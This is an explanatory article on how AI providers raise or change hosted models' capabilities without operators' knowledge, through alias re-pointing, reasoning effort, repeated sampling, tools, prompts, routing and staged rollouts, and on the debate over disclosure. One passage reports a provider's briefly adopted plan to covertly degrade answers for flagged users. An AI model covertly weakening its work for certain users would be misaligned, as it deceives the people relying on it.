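# Covert Capability Upgrades: Raising What an AI System Can Do Without Its Operator's Knowledge

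## What a covert capability upgrade is

A covert capability upgrade happens when a deployed artificial intelligence (AI) system becomes able to do more and nobody tells the person or organisation running it. Most commercial AI models run on their maker's computers or a cloud company's, and customers use them by sending requests over the internet that specify a model by name. The company hosting the model can assign that name to a different model, or change the software around the model, and the customer's program will usually keep working as before. Some AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks, can also add to their own abilities while in use.

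A developer who called deepseek-v4-flash on 27 July 2026 and again on 31 July reached two different models. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the Chinese company kept the model's architecture, size and calling method, and redid only the post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model carries out tasks. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026) lists scores that rose from 61.8 to 82.7 on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, and from 7.3 to 54.4 on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test. DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis also found a jump, from 40 to 50 points on its composite index.

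DeepSeek announced this upgrade on the day it happened. But developers did not have to change their code, so those who did not read the log had no particular reason to find out about it.

### Who can change what

The Future Society, a civil-society organisation, gives an example in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*. A healthcare start-up builds a mental-health assistant on another company's general-purpose model, and after a seemingly routine update to that model, the assistant begins to give dubious advice. The company that builds or hosts the model is the provider. The start-up is the operator, a term that also covers a professional who runs or supervises a system directly, such as a clinician or a pilot. The patients who type to the assistant are its users. A patient's family and a doctor who later has to deal with the advice are affected third parties,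 who may never have seen the system.

The provider can change nearly everything about the system. The operator picks the model name to call, writes its own instructions, connects its own data and tools, and can often set the reasoning effort, which is how much computation the model may use before it answers. Users control what they type and a few settings, and third parties control nothing.

A single model can have more than one provider, because cloud companies host models that others built. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service lacks, so the same OpenAI model behaves differently on the two services. An operator can also be its own provider. DeepSeek publishes the files for V4-Flash under a free licence, so a company can run its own copy and decide when that copy changes.

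### The three layers of a deployed system

Abraham and Bucknall divide what people call "the model" into three layers. The bottom one, the model layer, consists of the weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion of them. Training sets the weights, and further training changes them. Quantization also changes them, by storing them at lower precision to save memory.

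The system layer is everything around the weights that shapes the output. It includes the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, as well as tools such as web search, any memory of past sessions, filters that screen requests and answers, and the computing budget. It also includes the router, software that assigns each request to one of several models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026), ChatGPT sends some requests to the "Instant" model because the router classifies them as not needing a reasoning model, and others because the user has run out of credits for heavier models. The same person can therefore get answers from systems of different ability in one evening.

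The surface layer is the chatbot website, phone app, or application programming interface (API) through which people or other software reach the model. In July, DeepSeek upgraded the model behind its API but temporarily kept the old one on its app and website. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) documents the reverse with Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In October 2025, the web version's responses to a prompt containing ethnonationalist pseudo-science scored from 10 to 92, with higher scores meaning stronger validation. Two weeks later, they scored from 70 to 75. The API average was 24.8 both times. xAI documented no change. Musk reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts, so a system-layer edit is a plausible cause, though nobody outside the company can confirm it.

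### Aliases and snapshots

Operators mostly identify a model by its name. Some names always refer to one fixed version, called a snapshot. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to different models over time. For example, OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to a model currently used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 promises regular updates to the underlying model and recommends a different model for production work. Google offers similar names ending in "-latest", and says in *Continuing to bring you our latest models* that it will email customers two weeks before it changes the models behind these names.

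A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated version, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is a snapshot. A version number in the name doesn't guarantee that it will keep leading to the same model either. In September 2026 DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and, for compatibility, temporarily routed the name deepseek-v4-flash to its successor, V4.1 Flash. That name had led to three different models since April.

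The model behind an older DeepSeek name, deepseek-chat, changed even more. Abraham and Bucknall traced the name through ten documented releases in nineteen months, from May 2024. In one of them, DeepSeek merged its general and coding models and served the merged model under both old names.

Developers have long been uneasy about this. The programmer Simon Willison called OpenAI's alias chatgpt-4o-latest risky to build on because it tended to change without warning. In the OpenAI forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, another developer asked when gpt-4o had begun to point to a particular snapshot, which would help anyone trying to explain a change in their own product.

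Choosing a snapshot keeps the model's weights the same, but the provider can still change the system around them. Anthropic says that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the step that picks each word from the model's predictions) may all change under a fixed identifier, and that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. Such differences can be improvements. On 13 March 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in the component that processes images for GPT-5.4. The company said "No action is required" and noted that some uses might see better quality.

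### When an update is silent

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects the behaviour users see and that the provider makes without public disclosure. A disclosure counts only if it ties the change to a named version and an effective date. By this test, DeepSeek's July upgrade was not silent, since the log gives both. An unreported change to a safety filter would be silent even if the weights did not change.

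Silent updates and covert capability upgrades overlap, but many silent updates make a system worse or just different. An update is silent if the public isn't told about it, whereas an upgrade is covert only if the operator doesn't know about it. If a provider emailed every customer about an upgrade but published nothing, its operators would know and outside researchers would not. A changelog entry informs the public in principle but may reach few operators. Whether an entry that an operator never read counts as telling them is disputed.

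### Concealed or merely unannounced

A provider may actively hide a change or simply not announce it. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in August 2024 appears to be a case of simple omission. On 12 August the company posted that a new GPT-4o model had been in ChatGPT "since last week" (TechRadar, *ChatGPT just got a surprise update*, 2024), so people had been using the changed system for several days without notice. The release notes mentioned bug fixes and performance improvements. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's latest GPT4o model is probably a bit better*, OpenAI said it would have liked to explain how the responses differed but lacked the research methods to do so. Its evidence of improvement was that users tended to prefer the new version, which is weaker evidence than a measured gain on tasks.

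When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it publicly disclosed a policy of deliberately weakening some answers without letting the affected users know. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the 319-page safety document published with the model, originally described safeguards that would detect requests for help in developing frontier language models and weaken the answers. The passage that Willison (2026) reproduced lists the methods: modifying the prompt, steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity as it runs) and a light form of fine-tuning. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

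Researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic apologised and reversed course, saying that flagged requests would now go visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation, which is worth taking seriously as an argument for concealment. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower and produce fewer false alarms.

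Whether a change was hidden or just not mentioned affects blame and what remedy makes sense. It matters less to the operator's position, because either way the operator is relying on a system that has changed without their knowledge. Outsiders also find it very hard to tell the two apart. Anthropic put in writing that its limits were hidden by design, which is how the public knows.

### Raised, lowered or altered in manner

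Capability means what a system can accomplish on a class of tasks, which is separate from its tone and style. OpenAI's February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant mainly changed tone and style. The company described a more measured tone and answers that put the important information first, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the update was "not a huge change".

Updates often raise capability. The Future Society analysed 143 changelogs from five large developers, covering October 2023 to January 2025. Compared with their initial releases, updated models gained an average of 10.2% in accuracy on graduate-level questions and 32.3% on mathematical reasoning. The developers announced these updates, so the figures show how much a model can improve after release, but not how often it improves without an announcement.

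In practice, a model's manner and its capability are hard to separate. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports the results from the accompanying safety document. Answers on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, became about 12% shorter. The length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the harder version of the test. Factual errors rose on all six of OpenAI's measures, although they stayed below those of the August model. OpenAI disclosed all this, but the model's name stayed the same, and a user who noticed only the brisker tone would have missed the lower scores and additional errors, which mattered more. An update's purpose is therefore a poor guide to its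 effects, and a single update can raise capability on some tasks while lowering it on others.

### Changed by the provider or by the system itself

In all of these cases a company made the change, but an agent can also extend itself. Suppose an operator sets an agent to reconcile invoices, and the agent writes a small program for the awkward ones, saves it, and keeps using it. The agent can now do work it could not do before, though its weights and model name have not changed. Self-extension can involve new tools, stored skills, memory or permissions. Unlike a provider's update, it may happen without the provider's knowledge too, and no changelog will list it unless someone has arranged to record the agent's additions.

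### Why downgrades count as evidence

Clear examples of undisclosed upgrades are scarce. Cases where a system got worse or behaved differently are better documented, and much of that evidence applies to upgrades because the mechanisms are the same. A provider re-points an alias in the same way whether the new model is stronger or weaker. Anthropic planned to weaken answers through prompt changes and fine-tuning, which are also ordinary ways to improve them.

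Cases where a system got worse are good evidence of what providers can do without telling anyone, but weaker evidence of whether anyone would notice an improvement. People complain when a tool they depend on gets worse, as developers did earlier in 2026 over quiet changes to Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, which Goldman also mentions. They have less reason to complain, or even to look for a change, when it gets better.

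### Three views and what divides them

One view is that routine changes need no permission. Customers pay for a hosted service partly so that someone else will maintain it, and a provider that had to ask before every repair would leave known faults in place for longer. Another view is that operators must agree before a system they answer for becomes more capable. They tested and approved a particular system, and after an unexplained change users cannot tell why the same input now gives a different output, a problem researchers call update opacity. A third view is that the provider may make changes without asking but must disclose material ones in a form that outsiders can check. A change is material if it is large enough to affect whether and how an operator should rely on the system. Abraham and Bucknall, who built a Silent Updates Scorecard to measure providers' practice, argue for this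 view. The Future Society takes a similar position, with thorough risk assessments for updates that expand capabilities and lighter treatment or none for minor ones.

These positions differ less on small changes than they seem to, since few people want to require consent for a bug fix. They disagree more about larger changes, and much of that disagreement is about facts. If operators can reliably detect an unannounced upgrade, through their own observation or statistical tests, the provider's silence does them little harm and the case for new duties is weaker. If they cannot, they depend entirely on what the provider tells them.

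The permissive view also depends on whether an improvement can do harm. It is most persuasive if better systems simply produce better results. It is less persuasive if operators have built their checks and habits around the old version's mistakes, or if the new version scores higher on average but fails in new ways on the cases they care about.

Agents that extend themselves are hard to fit into rules based on consent or disclosure, or into the view that providers should be free to decide alone, because all three assume that some company decides on a change before it happens.

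Finally, Abraham and Bucknall doubt that existing rules already settle the matter. If the rules did, the argument would be mostly about enforcement. But as Abraham and Bucknall read them, frameworks such as the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining when a provider has to disclose such a change or test the system again.

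## How a deployed system's capabilities are raised without a visible change

A provider can make a hosted system more capable without changing its name or interface. The provider can replace the weights, let the model compute for longer, run it several times and keep one answer, add tools or memory, rewrite its standing instructions, or send more requests to a stronger model. Apart from replacing the weights, these changes need little or no further training.

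*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to estimate how much such additions improve a model. It measured each one by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training computation to get the same improvement on a test. If a model with a web browser scores as well as a model without one that took five times the computation to train, the gain from the browser is 5. Most of the techniques examined had gains above 5 and some above 20, while any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. The models they covered are also several generations old, and on newer models some of these techniques still produce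 large gains while others produce almost none.

### New weights behind the same name

To replace the weights, a provider trains the new version separately, loads it onto its servers and re-points the alias to it. Abraham and Bucknall traced ten releases behind the name deepseek-chat, and DeepSeek published before-and-after scores for five of them. Not every release improved performance. When DeepSeek moved the name to V3.2-Exp in September 2025, it said the new model performed on par with its predecessor (DeepSeek, 2025). It also cut API prices by more than half and kept the old version available for about two weeks so that developers could compare the two.

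| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat | What DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Following instructions (IFEval): 63.9% to 77.6% |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Mathematics (MATH): 55.0% to 71.0% |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Win rate in judged comparisons (ArenaHard): 68.3% to 76.3% |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Mathematics (MATH-500): 74.8% to 82.8% |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | No scores in the changelog |
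| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Competition mathematics (AIME): 39.6% to 59.4% |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | Scores on coding and command-line tasks, without earlier figures |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Fewer stray characters, better coding and search agents; no scores |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Performance on par with V3.1-Terminus |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | No scores in the changelog |

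In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name at an eleventh model, V4-Flash, and announced that it would retire the name three months later.

New weights can make a system more capable without making it slower or its answers longer. When DeepSeek upgraded its separate reasoning model in May 2025, the model's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 70.0% to 87.5%, and the company warned that complex tasks might use more tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text. But when it upgraded the model behind the name deepseek-flash on 17 October 2026, tasks took less time and answers became shorter. Scores still rose, from 36.8 to 42.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and from 31.2 to 42.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The price stayed the same. An operator watching for slower or longer answers would have missed this upgrade.

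A company that hosts another developer's model can also improve it by storing the weights at higher precision. Of the seven hosting services that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision of the models it served. *The Silent Versioning Problem in AI Inference* (Skelton, 2026), an article for the cloud company DigitalOcean, lists other parts that a host can change without renaming the model, including the hardware and the software that runs the weights.

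### More computation for each answer

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the user often sees little or none of this text. A higher reasoning effort leaves the weights unchanged but lets the model write more of these steps, which gives it room to try another approach or catch a mistake.

On the 180 tasks in *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a test of spatial skills in AI agents, Claude Opus 5 completed 35.0% at low effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. Maximum effort produced 3.4 times as much output and raised the estimated cost per task from $10.47 to $19.21. Returns diminished as effort increased. Going from low to medium effort added 4.4 percentage points for about 28,000 extra tokens per task, while going from high to maximum added 6.1 points for about 105,000. This fits a pattern in the research reviewed by *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), in which each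 further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computation again.

The effect of reasoning effort depends heavily on the model and the task. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tests whether models can work out what words such as "this" and "here" refer to. GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 without reasoning and 0.942 at its highest effort, where 1 is perfect. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgement, the score for Claude Fable 5.2's estimates was 12 times worse at low effort than at the default setting. But in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), where models pick the right dictionary sense of a word, GPT-5.5 scored 95.0% at low effort and gained only 0.6 points from more effort. The weaker GPT-5 Nano gained 7.3 points, and Grok 4.3 lost 0.2.

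Scores don't always rise steadily with reasoning effort. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 solved 59.1% of 44 software problems with no reasoning, 52.3% at medium effort and 79.5% at the highest setting tried. With so few problems, the drop at medium effort could be chance.

Operators can often choose an effort level, but the provider decides what each level means and which one is the default. A copy of ChatGPT's release notes (Devicebase, 2025) lists a September 2025 change that made "Standard" thinking time the default for Plus subscribers in place of "Extended". This presumably reduced the effort for subscribers who left the setting alone, and the opposite change would raise it. An operator's own setting may also have no effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a case in which another researcher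 tried to switch a hosted model's thinking mode on and off, and the provider accepted the instruction but ignored it.

More reasoning usually means a longer wait and, for API customers, a larger bill. According to *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), OpenAI counts reasoning tokens as output and charges for them at the output rate. Someone on a flat monthly subscription can notice only the longer wait. Token counts also don't always rise with the effort setting. In the same study, Gemini 3 Flash Preview used an average of 716 reasoning tokens per call at medium effort and 417 at high effort.

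### Several attempts, one answer

A provider can also run the model several times on the same request and return only one of the answers. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. To choose one, the provider can take the most common answer or use a checker, which is a program or another model that judges whether an answer is correct.

Suppose a model answers a two-option question correctly 60% of the time, and the provider has it make five independent attempts but shows the operator only one answer. If the provider uses a majority vote, the answer is right when three, four or five of the attempts are right. The probabilities of these outcomes are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, which add up to about 68%. If the provider instead uses a perfect checker to pick the answer, the system fails only when all five attempts are wrong. The probability of that is 0.4⁵, or about 1%,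 so the system is right about 99% of the time.

(With only two options, a perfect checker could settle the question after one attempt, since rejecting one answer reveals the other. The 99% figure is more useful as a guide to questions with many possible answers.)

The assumption that the attempts are independent is optimistic. An average of 60% often means some questions are easy for the model and others are hard. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. A vote over five attempts raises accuracy on the easy half to 99% but lowers it on the hard half to 16%. The average falls to about 58%, slightly worse than a single attempt. A perfect checker would still raise the average to about 92%.

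Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. A vote over 64 attempts made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second, because a minority of questions improved a great deal. An upgrade that slightly raises average accuracy can therefore lower accuracy on most hard questions.

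Voting over repeated attempts works better when there are many possible answers and the wrong ones differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the right answer can win the vote even if a model gives it only 30% of the time, as long as its errors all differ. It cites an older result in which voting over 40 attempts raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%. Reasoning makes wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 weights with reasoning on and off and compared pairs of wrong answers to the same question. For the larger model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, two wrong answers matched 48.7% of the time with reasoning and 29.7% without. But reasoning also left fewer questions on which a vote could make a difference, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

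In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested a more powerful set of six models at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They kept total computation fixed and compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded, which is the result a perfect checker would give. With ten attempts, success rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, where an above-median answer counted as a success. It rose by about 3 to 6 percentage points on two software benchmarks and a set of advanced mathematics problems. Newer models generally gained less, and three of them did worse on the mathematics problems with ten short attempts.

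Real checkers vary in quality. A provider can run tests on code and have a computer verify a formal proof, but most open-ended advice has no equivalent check. McFadyen and colleagues also let models revise and resubmit their answers to Humanity's Last Exam. The models gained 25.2 points when told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points otherwise.

Five attempts take roughly five times the computation of one, but the operator may see no sign of this. The attempts can run in parallel, so the operator waits only as long as the slowest one takes, and the final answer need not be any longer. If the provider absorbs the extra cost, the operator's bill also stays the same.

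### Tools, retrieval and memory

A tool lets a model look up or calculate something that it would otherwise have to recall or guess. The provider describes the tool in the model's instructions. When the model writes a request in the right format, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the input. The provider adds the tools in the cases covered here, though some agents install their own.

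In one of the early cases that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, researchers trained a fairly small model, Toolformer, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. Gains from tools can still be large. At its release in September 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 36.8 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 63.9 with them. That 27-point gain is more than four times what the October upgrade added on the same test.

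Some of this gain may come from finding published answers. In early trials for *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Liu and Han gave coding agents web access. In 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen trials, the agent fetched the official fix from the code-sharing site GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the internet. The improvement should be smaller for an operator whose problems have no answer online.

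Tools tend to leave more visible traces than the other routes. Answers may include links or refer to recent events, searches take time, and the retrieved text adds to the input that API customers pay for. Whether an operator has to agree to the tool depends on the product. In November 2026 DeepSeek opened its app's web search and file reading to API customers, who have to switch these features on, while in the app DeepSeek decides whether they are on.

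A provider can extend a system's memory by letting the model take in more text at once, saving notes from past sessions, or summarising the earlier parts of a long task. Summaries help because a model can only take in a limited amount of text. The simple coding agent mini-SWE-agent stops when its history exceeds this limit, whereas an agent that condenses its history can continue. Liu and Han cite a study in which better management of this history nearly doubled a small model's score when space was limited. Longer memory can increase the amount of input at each step, so it may show up as a higher bill. Users may also notice that the system remembers something from weeks ago.

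### The system prompt and the software around it

Changing the system prompt requires no training and can take effect for every customer at once. A provider might add an instruction to check calculations, or to use a tool the model has been underusing. The operator of a hosted system often can't see these instructions.

Researchers usually measure the effect of prompts together with tools and memory, as part of the harness or scaffold. Some have found very large effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher on a software test in xAI's own harness than in a public one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites scores from 33% to 62.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5, depending on how much effort went into drawing out its abilities.

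Liu and Han give good reasons to expect less from a typical update. They ran seven models in three established harnesses and, unlike most earlier researchers, repeated runs unchanged. No harness was consistently best, and switching harness changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same one. In eight of the twelve comparisons on their larger set of tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. They also note that one harness in an earlier study scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one, so some of the large gaps in the literature may come from poor set-ups. A provider with a competent harness will probably gain little from another rewrite, but one that repairs a bad harness could suddenly raise its system's capabilities.

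There were exceptions even among the established harnesses. OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue responses that hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model on a harder set of tasks, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. An update that helps operators using one model could do nothing for operators using another, or even hurt them.

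Changes to a harness can be easier to see in the cost than in the results. For one model, the most expensive harness cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest. Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, over which token use nearly doubled but the score did not improve significantly.

### Routing to a stronger model

A router can raise a system's average ability without any change to the models behind it. Suppose a weaker model answers 60% of questions correctly and a stronger one 80%. If the router sends a fifth of the requests to the stronger model, the system is right 64% of the time. If the provider raises that share to half, the figure rises to 70%.

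How much a system could gain depends on the gap between the models, which is often wide. In one benchmark that Liu and Han discuss, scores varied by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness, but by only 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model.

In March 2026 OpenAI reduced the main ChatGPT menu for Plus subscribers to three options: Instant, Thinking and Pro. TechRadar's *ChatGPT n’utilise pas une seule IA* explains that each option can lead to different models depending on the request and other factors, so two people using ChatGPT at the same time may be using different models even though their screens look the same. A pause followed by a longer, more structured answer could mean either that a heavier model responded or that the same model spent longer reasoning. API customers can't check directly either, because none of the nine providers Abraham and Bucknall studied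 discloses in its API responses how it routed a request.

### Staged rollouts and A/B tests

Providers often introduce a new version through a staged rollout, in which they move a small share of customers or requests to it first and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* announced a rollout in ChatGPT that started with paid plans, while all API developers got access at once. In an A/B test, the provider randomly assigns customers or requests to two versions and compares the results, such as which answers people prefer.

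During either process, two operators can use different systems under one name. Two clinics with the same contract might send the same question on the same day and get answers from the old and new versions respectively. If the provider divides traffic by request instead of by customer, a single clinic could get both. Gradual introduction also makes a large improvement look small in an average. If a tenth of customers receive a version that scores 20 points higher, the average across all customers rises by only 2 points.

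Releasing a new version to only some users at first limits how many people a fault can affect. But a clinic that tests the system during such a rollout learns only about the version it happened to reach.

### What 143 changelogs contain

According to *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, leading providers released only a handful of new foundation models in 2024 but updated them hundreds of times. The Future Society analysed 143 changelogs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI and, besides the accuracy gains described earlier, found that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk (the potential for large-scale harm) through new features, greater capabilities or wider deployment. Only 4.8% focused on safety and security.

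The 61.1% figure is The Future Society's judgement of what could raise risk, and it doesn't mean these updates caused harm. It also includes wider deployment, such as making an existing model available on new platforms, which need not change what the model can do.

Changelogs are also incomplete. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of nine providers publish them, but fewer than half document changes in how existing versions behave. The study therefore probably misses many changes to prompts, routing and reasoning effort, which providers can make without releasing a new model.

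## The case for changing a system without telling its operator

Providers sometimes have good reasons to change a system without telling its operator. AI systems need constant upkeep, and if providers had to ask or notify operators about every change, repairs would take longer and many notices would go unread. A second argument, which covers far fewer changes, is that some safeguards may work better if the people they are meant to stop can't tell when they have set one off.

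### Why models need upkeep

A model can become less accurate without being changed, because the world comes to differ from the data it was trained on. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) illustrates this problem, called dataset shift, with a diagnostic system. A hospital may replace its record-keeping software, causing the model to misread records in the new format. Gentrification may bring in patients with different illnesses. Or a celebrity's diagnosis with a rare condition may lead many more people to see a doctor about it, and a model trained when few patients did so may handle their cases badly.

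Researchers often recommend regular updates to keep a model accurate. This is the strongest part of the maintenance argument, because a hospital that refuses updates and keeps the version it approved may see the model's accuracy fall. Under the most intensive scheme that Hatherley describes, the developer continuously monitors performance and feeds new data into the model. There may then be no single moment when a new version arrives, so it isn't obvious what the developer would announce.

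Hatherley doesn't conclude that developers should update models without saying so. New training data can lower a model's overall accuracy, or its accuracy for the group it already serves worst. When two versions disagree, the newer one isn't always the one to believe.

Another argument for not telling operators is the number of updates, which ran to hundreds in 2024. If every change came with a notice, an operator that builds on two or three providers' models could get several a week, most of them irrelevant to its product. People who learn that notices rarely matter tend to stop reading them and may then miss an important one. But this argument supports announcing selected changes more than it supports announcing none.

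### What happened when a browser stopped asking

Web browsers provide some of the best evidence on what happens when a company stops asking users before it updates their software. *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) compared four browsers that delivered updates in different ways. In mid-2008, 45.2% of internet users who visited Google's servers had an outdated browser, which exposed them to web pages that infect a computer when opened. Google's Chrome, released that September, checked for updates every five hours and installed them in the background, and users could not turn this off.

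A browser reports its version whenever it requests a page, so Duebendorfer and Frei could count versions in Google's server logs. They followed each new release for 21 days. The table gives the best result among each browser's four most recent releases.

| Browser | How an update reached the user | Users on the new version after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | The browser installed it without asking | 97% |
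| Firefox | The browser downloaded it, then asked the user to install it | 85% |
| Safari | Apple's system-wide update service offered it | 53% |
| Opera | The user reinstalled the browser, making about ten decisions along the way | 24% |

After an earlier study, many users wrote in to explain why they put updates off. Prompts interrupted their work, sometimes during a public presentation. Some updates broke things or introduced an unfamiliar interface, and users could not always undo them.

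Duebendorfer worked for Google, and Dark Reading raised the question of bias at the time in *Google Chrome Update Scheme Beats Firefox, Safari, Opera*, though it didn't think this invalidated the findings. A bigger weakness is that people chose their own browsers, so those who had switched to a browser only a few months old may have differed from Opera users in other ways. But evidence from within a single browser also shows that the update method matters a great deal. When Apple began to require a recent operating system for Safari updates, the share of users on the new version after three weeks fell from 53% to at most 33%.

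The study supports updating software without asking users more strongly than it supports updating without telling them. Chrome did well because it removed a decision that users tended to postpone. Its silence probably left some users on old versions, because an update took effect only when they restarted the browser, and Chrome didn't tell them to restart. Duebendorfer and Frei recommended adding a gentle notice. Firefox, which prompted its users, was ahead for the first few days after a release.

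A company that hosts an AI model can move every customer to the new version at once, without waiting for a restart. It can do this whether or not it emails them, so telling operators need not slow the update down.

### From security patches to new abilities

Having one current version also helps the vendor. According to Duebendorfer and Frei, its support staff get fewer reports of bugs it has already fixed, and its engineers don't have to keep testing old versions on new platforms. The same reasoning applies to hosted models. Each old snapshot a provider keeps available is another system to run and monitor, and a weakness shared by several snapshots may need a separate fix in each.

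These are good reasons to deliver security patches automatically, but they apply less to upgrades that add abilities. Delaying a patch can hurt other people. In April 2009 the security company Finjan discovered a network of more than 1.9 million infected computers, which criminals had built mainly through malicious websites of the kind described above. Someone who declined a browser patch risked adding to such networks, which is a reason to override their choice. A clinic that stays on last month's model for another two weeks usually misses only an improvement. There are exceptions, such as when the old model gives dangerous advice and the new one doesn't.

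An operator's earlier tests remain a fair guide to the system after a good patch, because the patch fixes a flaw and leaves everything else alone. They are less reliable after an upgrade, because it changes how the system handles ordinary requests, which are what the operator tested.

The browser figures cover only minor versions. Duebendorfer and Frei left out moves between major versions because larger changes and occasional incompatibilities make users more reluctant to switch. They accept that a large update is sometimes not worth the trouble. The 97% figure therefore shows how quickly small fixes can spread, but is little evidence of how people fare after a big change.

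Defenders of silent updates can reply that fixes are hard to separate from upgrades. A provider that retrains a model to correct a flaw often changes its abilities as well, and may have no way to deliver the correction alone. This is a serious problem for any rule that treats fixes and upgrades differently. But it also gives operators more reason to want to know about fixes, because they can't safely assume that a fix will leave the model's abilities unchanged.

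Another reply is that people already accept silent change in web applications, most of which don't show a version number, and that many customers have agreed to terms of service that allow changes. Duebendorfer and Frei make the point about web applications, but they say that service quality has to stay high and that the software has to remain compatible and respect users' privacy. They also acknowledge that silent updates shift control from the user to the vendor, and that some developers need to control which version they run, mostly for testing. A company that builds a medical product on a hosted model is much more like one of those developers than like a webmail user.

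The maintenance argument therefore strongly supports letting providers make repairs, especially urgent ones, without asking first, but it is a much weaker justification for keeping quiet about them afterwards.

### Testing new versions on customers

Maintenance also includes testing whether a new version is better, and providers often do this with A/B tests on their customers. For example, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it ran A/B tests on its chatbot and on Claude Code, and analysed 40,000 conversations per model on each product. Some customers therefore probably used the stronger model before the company announced it.

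If a provider may give a new version to all its users without asking, it seems odd to object when it gives the version to half of them and measures the result, but many people do. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants across nine areas of life. According to its abstract, quoted in Collins's *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?*, people often approved of giving everyone policy A or giving everyone policy B, though neither had been tested. But they disapproved of a randomised experiment to find out which was better, even when there was no reason to prefer one to the other.

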